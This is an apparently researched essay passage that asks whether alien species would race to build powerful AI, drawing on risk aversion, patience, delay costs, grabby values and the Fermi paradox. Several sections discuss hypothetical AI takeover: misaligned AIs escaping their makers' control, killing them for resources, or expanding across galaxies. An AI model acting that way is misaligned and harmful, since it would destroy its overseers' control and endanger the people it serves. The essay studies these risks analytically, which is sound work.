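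Now suppose a drought or a good summer affects every gambler at once. The gamblers' numbers double in a good generation and shrink to 0.6 of their size in a bad one. A good and a bad generation together multiply them by 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2, or about 1.10 per generation. The cautious animals multiply by 1.44 over the same two generations.

| Animals, starting with 100 | Long-run growth factor | Number after 20 generations |
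|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.20 | About 3,800 |
| Gamblers with separate luck | 1.30 | About 19,000 |
| Gamblers with shared luck, in ten good and ten bad generations | 1.10 | About 620 |

Selection takes many generations to reliably favor the cautious here. After 20 generations, gamblers with shared luck still outnumber the cautious about a quarter of the time, because they happen to get twelve or more good generations. After 200 generations, they are ahead only about one time in 70.

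In *The origin of risk aversion*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) derived the general result that risk aversion evolves when individuals share reproductive risk, and indifference to risk evolves when they face it separately. They argue that this holds across species, whatever their physiology or genes. Brennan and Lo (2011) pointed out in *The Origin of Behavior*, which presents an earlier version of the model, that the animals do not need a nervous system. The result therefore applies in theory to aliens, which makes it a firmer basis for predicting their temperament than an analogy from ants or empires.

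We can only guess how many planets impose shared risks on their inhabitants. A species that lives in one river basin, or breeds in the same week everywhere, would face more shared risk than a species spread over many climates. A world with violent swings in temperature might produce more cautious creatures than a mild one.

Small groups can favor caution even when each animal's luck is independent. In a large population, some gamblers fail while others succeed, so the trait survives. In a small group, a gambler may be the only one with the trait, and if it fails the trait is lost. The geneticist John Gillespie showed in the 1970s that the resulting penalty on a risky trait is roughly the variance in number of offspring divided by the number of animals in the group. The gamble above has a variance of 0.49, so in a group of 150 the penalty is about 0.003, far less than the gamblers' advantage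 of 0.1.

Group size therefore matters mainly when the safe and risky options are almost equally good on average. In computer simulations of such evenly matched gambles, where each individual gambled once in its life, populations of 100 evolved a clear preference for safer bets, while populations of 5,000 or more evolved little or none. The preference also faded when the stakes were small or when individuals faced the gamble many times in their lives.

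Other pressures can favor risk-taking. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, found in simulations that population size, the way generations replace each other and the number of decisions in a lifetime can all change which behavior wins, sometimes in unexpected ways. In the simulations of *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, risky preferences spread when more types competed in a finite population. If that holds outside simulations, the crowded planets where an AI race is most likely may also tend to produce risk-takers.

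### Why cautious species keep some gamblers

Shared luck does not make every animal cautious. Brennan and Lo allow the members of one lineage to choose differently even though they inherit the same tendency. If a share f of a lineage takes the gamble above, its numbers multiply by 1.2 + 0.8f in a good generation and by 1.2 − 0.6f in a bad one. Over one of each, that makes

(1.2 + 0.8f)(1.2 − 0.6f) = 1.44 + 0.24f − 0.48f²

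which is largest when f is 1/4. A lineage in which a quarter of the members gamble grows by about 1.212 per generation, slightly faster than one in which nobody does. The difference is so small that the mixed lineage needs more than 200 generations to become ten times as numerous as the cautious one, but over evolutionary time it wins.

Biologists call this bet-hedging. Desert plants do something similar when seeds from the same parent sprout in different years, so that one dry spring does not kill them all. Under Brennan and Lo's rule, every member of the lineage should play safe only if the safe option yields at least 1.3, the average of the gamble, and every member should gamble only if the safe option yields less than about 0.92. Between those values, the most successful lineage has some members that play safe and some that gamble.

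A lineage does best when some of its members take even deadly risks. If the risky option yielded either 2.8 offspring or none, the most successful lineage would still have one member in eight take it, because the other seven would carry on the line if the risk failed. A species with a long history of shared disasters would therefore probably have a cautious majority and a permanent minority of risk-takers.

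### Would old caution cover a new danger?

Hedging works only if the careful members of a species survive the bad years that kill the gamblers, and an AI takeover would not spare them. Suppose that gamblers leave 1.3 offspring each and careful animals 1.2, and that the gambling carries a 1% chance per generation of killing the whole species. Gamblers who start as 1% of the population become the majority after about 58 generations. The disaster kills the careful animals too, so caution never leaves a careful animal with more descendants than a gambler has.

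A species' ancestors never faced an AI takeover, so any caution it has about AI must carry over from its caution about older dangers, such as drought or poisonous food.

There is some reason to think such caution would carry over, because evolved habits can persist where they are no longer useful. When people guess the results of a biased coin, many call heads about as often as it comes up. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, they are right 52% of the time, while someone who always called heads would be right 60% of the time. Experimenters have found this behavior, called probability matching, in thousands of people and in other animals. Brennan and Lo explain it as a hedge against shared risks that persists where no risk is shared. Psychologists have other explanations, such as that people look for patterns in random sequences.

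The experimental paper *To maximize or randomize?* suggests that our attitudes to risk reflect the dangers our ancestors faced, and that people may not be able to tell risks they share from risks they face separately. An alien with similar limits might be wary of AI without understanding why it is dangerous. But its species would also inherit the minority who gamble, and a few gamblers are enough to cause a takeover.

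For example, if each of five teams had a one-in-four chance of gambling, at least one would gamble 76% of the time. Greater caution helps only if it also makes the most reckless groups rare. If one group in 20 is reckless and 20 groups can build a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one is reckless is 64%. If only one in 200 is reckless, the chance falls to 10%. It rises back to 63% once the technology becomes cheap enough for 200 groups to use it.

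Caution can also lower enmity, e, in the 2013 race model, where a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and disaster at 0. A risk-averse team is more willing to settle for a rival's success than gamble on its own, so it places a higher relative value on it. Taking the square root of each value is a simple way to represent this. The values of 1 and 0 don't change, but a rival's success worth 0.25 becomes worth 0.5, so e falls from 0.75 to 0.5. With two teams, μ = 1 and nobody's capability known, the chance of disaster falls from 33% to zero.

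At e = 1 this effect disappears. A rival's success is then worth 0, and because the square root of 0 is still 0, the two teams run a 50% risk however cautious they are. Caution therefore reduces the risk only when rivals see each other's victory as a middle outcome, worse than winning but better than disaster.

Ordinary differences in caution seem to matter little among humans. They did not predict players' choices in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, and a worried American public has not stopped the AI race. But an alien species could be far more cautious than any human.

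### Long lives and patience

Patience, the weight a creature gives to the distant future, is easy to confuse with caution or slowness. Selection shapes patience too. In a population of steady size, a child born later adds as much to a parent's line as a child born now, but the parent may die before having it. Selection should therefore favor discounting the future at roughly the yearly risk of death. An animal with a 10% risk of dying each year should value a benefit 50 years away at about 0.5% of its value today, while one with a 1% risk should value it at about 61%. Long-lived creatures on a safe planet should be more patient than short-lived ones, if they plan ahead at all.

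Whether patience reduces the danger of a race depends on how long a victory lasts. Suppose that a rival's win costs a team everything for T years, after which life returns to what it would have been, while a disaster costs everything forever. Let d be the weight a team gives to next year compared with this year. Its enmity is then

e = 1 − d^T

If the winner dominates for a century (T = 100) and the losing team discounts the future by 5% a year (d = 0.95), e is about 0.99. If it discounts by only 0.1% a year (d = 0.999), e is about 0.1. With five teams and μ = 1, this drop in e cuts the chance of disaster in the 2013 model from 80% to zero, because patient teams know they can outlast a defeat.

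If the winner can stay in power forever, both teams have an enmity of 1 and patience makes no difference. Most earlier technologies gave a lead that wore off within decades. The lead from powerful AI might last, since AI could help a regime preserve itself indefinitely. A patient species would also have more reason to fear permanent defeat than one that hardly thought about the next century.

A long-lived species would lose a smaller share of its members during a delay in AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of all humans, so about 7% of those alive at the start of a ten-year delay would die before seeing the medicines AI might invent. In a species whose members live for a thousand years, only about 1% would. The same leaders could also deal with each other for centuries, which makes it easier to cooperate through repeated favors. But they may also hold on to power, or to a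 mistaken theory of how to control AI, for just as long.

### Why slowness alone changes little

Slowness seems to buy time, yet it also lengthens every task that needs the time. Suppose that a species must do D units of work to build a dangerous AI and S units to learn how to control it. If it does the first kind of work at a rate of c units a year and the second at a rate of a, it learns in time when

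S/a ≤ D/c

If a species thinks at a tenth of human speed, both a and c are divided by ten. Both sides of the inequality become ten times as large, so the order of events stays the same. If humans needed 20 years to build the AI and 30 to learn to control it, they would learn to control it ten years too late. The slow species would need 200 and 300 years, and would be a hundred years too late. If its politics were also ten times slower, a treaty that takes humans 25 years would take it 250, which is still after the AI is built.

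The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, describes the main motive for a pause as letting work on safety and governance catch up with AI's capabilities. A pause can do that because it slows only the work on capabilities, whereas slower minds would slow both kinds of work.

Differences in speed within a species matter more than its average speed, because the fastest group determines when a dangerous AI arrives, while a treaty needs the agreement of every important party, including the slowest. Suppose a typical laboratory would take 30 years to build the AI and a typical government would take 20 years to agree to controls. If every group moved at the typical speed, the controls would come ten years before the AI. But if the fastest laboratory is 30% faster than average and the slowest government is 30% slower, the AI arrives after about 23 years and the controls after about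 29. A uniformly slow species would therefore do better than a mixed one with the same average speed. Safety research suffers less from such differences as long as the fastest researchers publish, since everyone can then use their results.

Slowness can help a species coordinate if it delays technology more than thinking. Creatures in an ocean might argue and negotiate as quickly as humans do but need thousands of years to learn to work metal and make chips. Their institutions would then have far longer to develop between one dangerous invention and the next. Humans took 18 years after the first atomic bomb to agree on a treaty banning most nuclear tests. With ten times as long between inventions, more of them would arrive after the rules for the previous one were in place.

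### Fast machines and slow makers

Slow thinking becomes a disadvantage once machines do the research. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) expects that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. A system a hundred times faster than a human would be a thousand times faster than an alien who thinks at a tenth of human speed. The machines would set the pace of AI progress, but the aliens would still make political decisions at their own speed. A warning sign six months before a takeover would give them only as much thinking time as humans get in 18 days.

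The aliens could also use machines for safety work, which would speed it up too. But they would have to decide whether to trust the results, and they would check them at their own pace. If they skipped the checks to keep up, they would depend on AI systems whose goals they had not yet learned to control.

A slow species would also have stronger reasons to hand decisions to machines. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so leaders who think ten times slower than humans would have the equivalent of three minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. Machines that could judge the alarm, trade, fight or do science for them would be much more useful to them than to humans. The larger that advantage, the stronger the incentive to race. This is guesswork, but it suggests that slow minds might build fast ones sooner than their general pace would imply.

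Slowness also means more years of exposure to other dangers. If a civilization faces a 0.1% chance of ruin each year, it has about an 8% chance of being ruined in 81 years, roughly the time since the first atomic bomb. A species that takes ten times as long to cover the same history has a 56% chance. This applies to dangers whose yearly odds don't depend on how fast the species acts, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions or faulty warning systems. For dangers that come from decisions, such as wars, the total risk stays about the same.

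A reader of Soares's essay thought that even the human pace was more dangerous than it looks. The reader expected most alien species to fail their own version of the Berlin or Cuban crisis, or to be sterilized by a virus, and some would never develop AI. Slow species would be exposed for longer to the risks that grow with time.

### What a long delay costs

A species that can wait would lose surprisingly few resources by doing so. In the comments on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, the essay in which Soares made his guess about aliens, a reader called Amelia argued that a 500-year "sabbatical" from AI would reduce the share of resources humans could ever reach by only "an epsilon", meaning a tiny amount. She added that the delay would greatly improve the expected outcome if the worries about AI safety were sound. Bensinger agreed, and explained that the essay was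 about never building superintelligence, not about delaying it by 500 years.

Astronomy supports the case for waiting. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth, even at the speed of light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three pass out of reach each year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. Over 500 years, the loss would be about 1,500 galaxies, or one part in ten million.

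Longer delays increase the loss only slightly. Ord puts it at about 0.02% for a million years and 2% for 100 million, and these figures hardly change whether spacecraft travel at 2% of the speed of light, 100%, or anything in between. He assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but says this is not settled. In *The precipice* (2020), he had already concluded that the loss gives humanity no reason to hurry.

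Ord argues that a delay is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of success by a larger proportion than it shrinks the reachable universe. Raising that chance from 25% to 26% would be a 4% gain, which would justify waiting about 200 million years. A species that took 5,000 years to do what humans do in 500 would lose one part in a million of the reachable universe.

A species would lose more by waiting if there were other civilizations, because they might claim galaxies in the meantime. Suppose that aliens lived 100 million light-years away in every direction, slightly closer than Soares expects, that they set out when humans would have without a delay, and that everyone expanded at nearly the speed of light. The two sides would meet about 50 million light-years from Earth. If humans started 500 years late, the border would be 250 light-years closer to Earth, and they would lose about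 one part in 67,000 of their territory. That loss is 150 times Ord's figure for the same delay, but it is still tiny.

The larger drawback of a delay is the other dangers that build up during it. By Greenblatt's estimates for humans, going from hardly any effort to strong international cooperation raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from 25% to 93%. If a 500-year pause brought the same improvement, it would be worth taking as long as the civilization had at least a 27% chance of surviving everything else for 500 years. That allows a yearly risk of up to about 0.26%, or one in 380. A united and peaceful planet might well stay under that limit, but a planet of hostile nuclear powers might exceed it and would also have the most trouble keeping a pause going.

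A shorter pause would carry far less risk. Greenblatt's best scenario gains only ten years, and over that time a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 1%. A species that thinks at a tenth of human speed would need a century for the same work, so its risk would be about 10%.

This leaves out the people who would die during the pause. At the present rate, about 30 billion humans would die during a 500-year pause, including everyone alive at the start. Someone who cares mostly about people already alive, or who wants to live longer, could reasonably object to the pause even though it would put almost no galaxies out of reach. In a species that lived for a thousand years, about half of those alive at the start would still be alive at the end.

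## Which species the estimate should count

The share of species that race depends on which species the estimate counts. Patient, united or peaceful species might make up most of the intelligent life in the universe but only a minority of the species that build powerful AI. They might be rarer still among the species whose successors end up with most of the galaxies.

In a hypothetical group of 100 intelligent species, 70 would stay calm and 30 would race if powerful AI came within reach. All 30 racing species get that far, but only 30 of the calm ones do, because the other 40 either never industrialize or decide against going that far. In this example, the successors of a racing species, either its descendants or an AI that took over from them, eventually hold four galaxies for every one held by a calm species' successors.

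| What the estimate counts | Calm | Racing | Share that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent species | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Species that build powerful AI | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Galaxies their successors hold | 30 | 120 | 80% |

People who ask whether aliens would avoid an AI race usually have the species that build AI in mind, and Soares's guess of one third also covers advanced species. But counting only those species leaves out any that saw the danger and decided never to build powerful AI, even though such a species avoids the race most completely. Counting galaxies instead of species addresses a different question, about whom humans might one day meet and who will shape most of the future.

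### A chain of contests

In *The convergent path to the stars* (2025), Maxime Riché weights alien civilizations by the resources their descendants will hold, then asks who shapes those with the most weight. Riché defines these "shapers" as the smallest group whose traits would predict a civilization's effects 80% as well as everyone's traits would. On Earth, they might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand.

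Riché argues that a series of contests, many of them close to winner-takes-all, determines who these people are. The last column of the table is a rough guess based on Earth's history.

| Competitors | Likely winner, according to Riché | How long the contest lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of chemistry | Life based on carbon and water | Billions of years |
| Planets | Those that stay habitable for billions of years | Billions of years |
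| Species | The first one clever enough, probably a land predator that learns well from others | Millions of years |
| Regions | Those with many people, plentiful energy, and coasts or rivers | Thousands of years |
| States | Those that reward science and economic freedom | Centuries |
| Firms | Large sellers of digital products | Decades |
| Individuals | Leading politicians, executives and AI researchers | Years |

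In most of these contests, whoever gets ahead early has the advantage. If the same is true on other planets, the people closest to the first powerful AI will come from the fastest firm in the fastest state, whatever the rest of their species is like. A planet with a few thousand hasty inhabitants would then behave as if everyone were hasty, even if a billion others were patient.

Riché also lists filters that stop some species from reaching the stars. War and engineered pandemics remove species that cooperate badly, while other filters work against species that develop slowly. A species that took 10 to 100 times as long as humans to reach space might lose some of its intelligence on the way, just as human brains may have shrunk since farming began, though researchers dispute this. If growth is slow, people might stop supporting science because it brings them too little. A slow and very peaceful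 society could also drift into beliefs that threaten its survival, since no rival would punish the mistake. Together, the filters would leave species about as quarrelsome and as quick to develop as humans. Riché considers the filters much weaker than the contests and calls several speculative.

Riché says the post leaves out the arguments against its claim. One is that the contests among chemistries and planets last for billions of years, so they reward species that evolve early, and rushing to build AI makes almost no difference to the outcome. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that humanity could meet expanding aliens in 200 million to two billion years. A species that spent an extra thousand years negotiating treaties would use at most one part in 200,000 of that time.

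The later contests are fast enough for haste to matter, but they can also end before anyone builds AI. In Riché's account, a region wins by becoming at least about ten times as powerful as the others. A region that strong might conquer the rest and leave its planet with a single polity. A hive species with one colony would have no states or firms to compete. Riché built the chain from Earth's history, so its predictions are best for planets like Earth.

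### Do the grabbiest inherit the galaxies?

Influence might also go to the species that most want to expand. Jim Buhler named this idea in a 2023 essay, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, borrowing "grabby" from Hanson and colleagues, who use it for civilizations that spread quickly and keep what they take. He argues that values leading to more expansion should be more common among the civilizations that control the most.

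Buhler expects this selection to work mostly inside civilizations. Hanson suggested in 1998 that settlers at the edge of an expanding wave would come to value whatever keeps them at the edge. If each eager colony founded 2 new colonies per generation and each careful one founded 1.9, the careful colonies would fall from half of the total to about 7% after 50 generations. This selection never starts if the civilization fixes its values early, for instance by building them into an AI that never changes.

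One reader replied that selection is probably fairly weak inside civilizations and "extremely weak" between them, because it needs many different groups that compete for a long time. The people now trying to control powerful AI seem only somewhat more grasping than average, and the reader added that even this tendency could reverse if the US government took over the AI projects.

Buhler answered by imagining two factions that jointly control an AI. "Pure grabbers" value expansion almost for its own sake, and "safe grabbers" want it only if it is safe. If the factions expand separately, the pure grabbers get ahead. Buhler wrote that one should expect AI labs focused on capabilities to beat labs focused on safety for the same reason. If the safe grabbers join the pure ones in order to restrain them, they slow the project down and lose their places in it, except for the few who don't push hard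 for safety.

The comparison with AI labs is plausible, but Buhler assumes it, so the argument can't also be evidence about the labs. The labs' record is less clear, since Anthropic called for slower development and stayed among the leaders, but slowed down very little itself.

The answer may depend on how fast spacecraft can travel. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models civilizations that expand in waves. A wave's radius is proportional to its speed, so the volume it fills is proportional to the cube of its speed. A civilization that expands at 90% of the speed of light fills 5.8 times as much space as one that started at the same time and expands at 50%. At 99% and 98%, the difference is only 3%. If even civilizations that care less about expanding can travel at nearly the speed of light, those that want more galaxies won't get many more.

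Buhler also gives a reason why values might matter little. Civilizations with goals other than expansion could expand first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue those goals later. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilization devoted to filling space with happy lives would spread nearly as fast as one that wanted only to spread.

Caution can also be a motive to expand. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) quotes an argument by Miller and Felton that even a peaceful species with no desire for territory might settle nearby stars in self-defense, in case an aggressive species evolved elsewhere. A species could therefore be careful with AI and still want many galaxies. Selection for expansion would then favor AI racers only if they are keener to leave home than careful species are.

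Species that stay at home, on the other hand, count for almost nothing when the estimate counts galaxies. Hanson and colleagues call a civilization "loud" if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and "quiet" if it fails at any of these. They estimate that loud civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. They don't estimate how many quiet civilizations there are, but they calculate that we should expect even one other to have ever been active in our galaxy only if fewer than about one quiet civilization in 10,000 turns loud. Quiet civilizations would then outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one and still hold almost no space. If a larger share turn loud, quiet civilizations must be too rare for us to expect another one in our galaxy's history.

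Some quiet civilizations would be peaceful, but others would be dead, including any that their own AI destroyed, so even a very high ratio would not show that peaceful species are common. The estimates also assume that evolution had to pass several very improbable steps to produce intelligence. Kipping notes that other scientists have forcefully challenged this idea. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, covers a similar model by researcher S. Jay Olson, in which a few "ambitious" civilizations take over huge regions about a billion light-years from us.

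Buhler argued in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* that studying the values of expanding aliens is no harder than modeling how they spread. One reader warned that current ideas about alien life may be "non-empirical guesswork", but that objection applies equally to models of how aliens spread.

### Why cooperation might pay

These arguments also leave out that racing species lose control of their AI more often. Greenblatt's worst and best estimates of takeover risk for humans, 75% and 7%, can stand in for the risks to racing and calm species. In the invented example, 30 species of each kind build AI. On average, 7.5 of the racing species and about 28 of the calm ones would keep control. Racing species would then make up half of the AI builders but only 21% of those that keep control.

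The share of galaxies held by the racing species' successors depends on what a misaligned AI does after a takeover. If it expands as its makers would have, the successors still hold 80% of the galaxies, though most of them are AIs. If it never leaves its planet, their share drops to about 52%. Will Aldred pointed out in a reply to Buhler that misaligned AIs would partly undo the selection of values. An AI that escaped its makers' control could want almost anything, whatever evolution, culture and competition had favored in them.

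Cooperation might also help a species reach space. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché quotes an exchange between Simon Knutsson and Brian Tomasik. Knutsson suggested that a species must learn to cooperate before it can settle other worlds, because constant fighting would exhaust it. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule could also stop the fighting, as could loyalty within a group that doesn't extend to outsiders. A species that reached space in either of these ways might be united but hostile to strangers.

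Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes an attempt by Blanco and colleagues (2026) to simulate such differences. They simulated ten imagined future societies 200 times each, over 1,000 years. Some never collapsed, while others had advanced technology for only about 38% of their existence. The outcome depended on how the type of government combined with natural hazards and pressure on resources. Because the researchers chose the rules the societies followed, the simulations can show that government could matter this much, but not how often it does.

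### What one racing species shows

Humans are the only species anyone has observed approaching powerful AI, and they are racing. To see how much we can learn from this one case, let q be the share of AI-building species that race, and start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before counting humans, the expected share is 1/2.

If the true share is q, a species picked at random races with probability q. Observing one racing species therefore weights each value of q in proportion to q, which changes the probability density from a constant 1 to 2q. The new expected share is the integral of q × 2q from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The chance that the share is below x is now x², so there is a 5% chance that it is below √0.05, or about 0.22, and a 5% chance that it is above √0.95, or about 0.97. This range is wide, so the human case rules out little except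 the idea that hardly any species race.

The answer is very different if we start by thinking it equally likely that evolution drives nearly every species to race (q = 0.95) or leaves nearly every species calm (q = 0.05). Observing one racing species then raises the probability of the first possibility to 95% and the expected share of species that race to about 0.9. A single case is strong evidence if a general law decides the matter, but much weaker evidence if the outcome depends on accidents of geography and history. Earlier sections found evidence for both, since natural selection seems to be universal but the number of states on a planet does not.

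Even 2/3 may be too high, because people ask this question mainly when a race is under way. A calm species might ask it much less often, or never. If only racing species ask, everyone who asks will find that their own species is racing, whatever the true share q of species that race. The observation is then no evidence about q, and the expected value of q stays at 1/2. If a calm species is a tenth as likely to ask as a racing one, the share of askers whose species races is q/(q + 0.1(1 − q)), and the expected value of q after the observation is about 0.56.

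Philosophers disagree about this correction. Some accept the self-indication assumption, a rule for giving more weight to hypotheses on which more people are in one's situation. The number of people in a universe who ask about races while in the middle of one is proportional to q, so applying the rule brings the answer back to 2/3.

Naudé goes further than either figure and argues that if nothing about AI's development on Earth is special, we should expect it to take the same course elsewhere. But we can learn little about how varied a group is from one typical member. Humans could be ordinary in a galaxy where a third of species behave quite differently. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted by Riché, said the data consist of "only one sample".

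We can't learn how races end from the human case, either, because only a species that still has control can ask how they end, just as only the survivors in Rönn's sealed rooms could look back. The human case also isn't evidence about settling galaxies, because humans haven't settled any other planet.

### What the silent sky shows

If takeovers were common, they might have left traces that astronomers could see, or an absence of civilizations that needs explaining. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, although the galaxy is old enough for many to have arisen and spread. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Robin Hanson proposed that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization spreading through space is extremely improbable, and this barrier is known as the Great Filter. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra,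 2026) describes the idea as a way to reframe the paradox.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) proposed that AI is that filter. Rival groups might turn AI into weapons and start a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop, or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers to take the energy and space they use. A species with settlements on several planets would be safer, since some settlements could survive a disaster and learn from it, but Garrett expects AI to advance much faster than space travel. Most civilizations would then last only 100 to 200 years after they begin using radio.

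Garrett tests this idea with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form by the fraction that develop technology and by the average lifetime L of a civilization that uses radio. If about 0.1 suitable planets form per year and, optimistically, 10% of them produce such a civilization, the galaxy contains 0.01 × L of these civilizations at any time. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilizations, too few for present surveys to find.

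The optimistic 10% matters more than anything in Garrett's argument about AI. Many biologists would put that figure orders of magnitude lower. If it were one in ten million and civilizations lasted ten million years, the galaxy would still contain an average of only 0.1 civilizations at a time, and the sky would be silent even without AI.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate that if intelligent life is common, the silence means civilizations last at most about 5,000 years, 25 to 50 times as long as Garrett proposes. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction. Something other than AI could also keep lifetimes short. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that alien populations shrink until they die out, and that their machines,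 which never become conscious, stop working after them.

The main objection to Garrett is that after a takeover, a misaligned AI might spread to other stars, where it would be as visible as any other civilization. The researcher Katja Grace made this argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. An AI that remade the reachable universe to suit its goals would have passed the whole Great Filter, so if this had happened near us, our part of the universe would look different. Garrett accepts that machine civilizations would be especially suited to space travel. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) applies the same reasoning to any civilization that dies after building self-replicating machines, because the machines would carry on without it.

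Such expansions could occupy many galaxies even if they rarely started. In Kipping's model, a galaxy becomes occupied when an expansion starts there or arrives from another galaxy. If expansions travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they need to start in only slightly more than about one galaxy in a million for half of all galaxies to be occupied by now. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough.

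Garrett's proposal can survive this objection if every misaligned AI stays home or dies with its makers, as it might in a nuclear war, which is a strong assumption. If 1,000 AIs had taken over in our galaxy and each had only a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. Astronomers use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the silence by assuming that every civilization makes the same choice.

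Others think AIs might have a common reason to stay put. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American) that intelligent machines would not have evolved by natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* disputes this and argues that humans are more likely to be among the first species in the galaxy to get this far. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI advisers would talk civilizations out of expanding for prestige.

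In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) accepts Popov's point about prestige but doubts that every AI would refuse to make backups. A ten-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light has about as much energy as a square kilometer of solar panels in space collects in a few hours, and such probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age. Even a small risk of disaster at home would justify sending some. Ivliev concludes that no old, stable civilization near us ever learned to run its industry in space without help, though one that did might be quiet enough for telescopes to miss. A misaligned AI that outlived its makers could presumably learn to do this too, so Ivliev's argument counts against Garrett's proposal unless the AIs usually perish as well.

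The silence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because we could not have evolved in a galaxy others had already taken over. Hanson and colleagues show that if aliens expand at more than about 75% of the speed of light, civilizations like ours are more likely than not to see nothing, since a wave of expansion we could see would usually have reached us already. Expanding aliens could hold nearly half the universe without our seeing any sign of them.

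As a rough example, suppose that before looking at the sky, someone gives 60% to intelligent life being rare, 25% to its being common with some civilizations visibly expanding, 10% to its being common but staying at home, and 5% to its being common and nearly always destroying itself before it expands. An empty sky rules out the second possibility and raises the others to 80%, about 13% and about 7%. Garrett's kind of disaster becomes somewhat more likely, but so do contented species that never leave home, and both remain much less likely than intelligent life being rare.

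The self-indication assumption changes this result, because it favors universes with many civilizations at our stage. Such civilizations are then much less likely to be rare, so something must stop nearly all of them from expanding. Grace concludes that we are unlikely to face an AI that takes over and then expands. But the same reasoning implies that humans are also unlikely to settle space peacefully, and it does not apply to takeovers by AIs that stay at home. The economist James Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, notes that a filter ahead of us and a hostile AI that expands cannot both be our fate. Evidence for one therefore casts doubt on the other, so strong evidence for both might be more hopeful than strong evidence for only one.

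If astronomers find a civilization, it may not be typical. A telescope can detect a source that is four times as bright from twice as far away, so the volume it can search grows with brightness to the power 3/2. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025) uses this rule to show when brief, loud civilizations outnumber lasting, quiet ones among those we detect. If civilizations are loud for a millionth of the time, we will probably detect a loud one first as long as loud ones are more than 10,000 times as bright as quiet ones. If a civilization that is losing control of its technology gives off such a burst, the first aliens humans find could be among the most reckless, even if such civilizations are rare.
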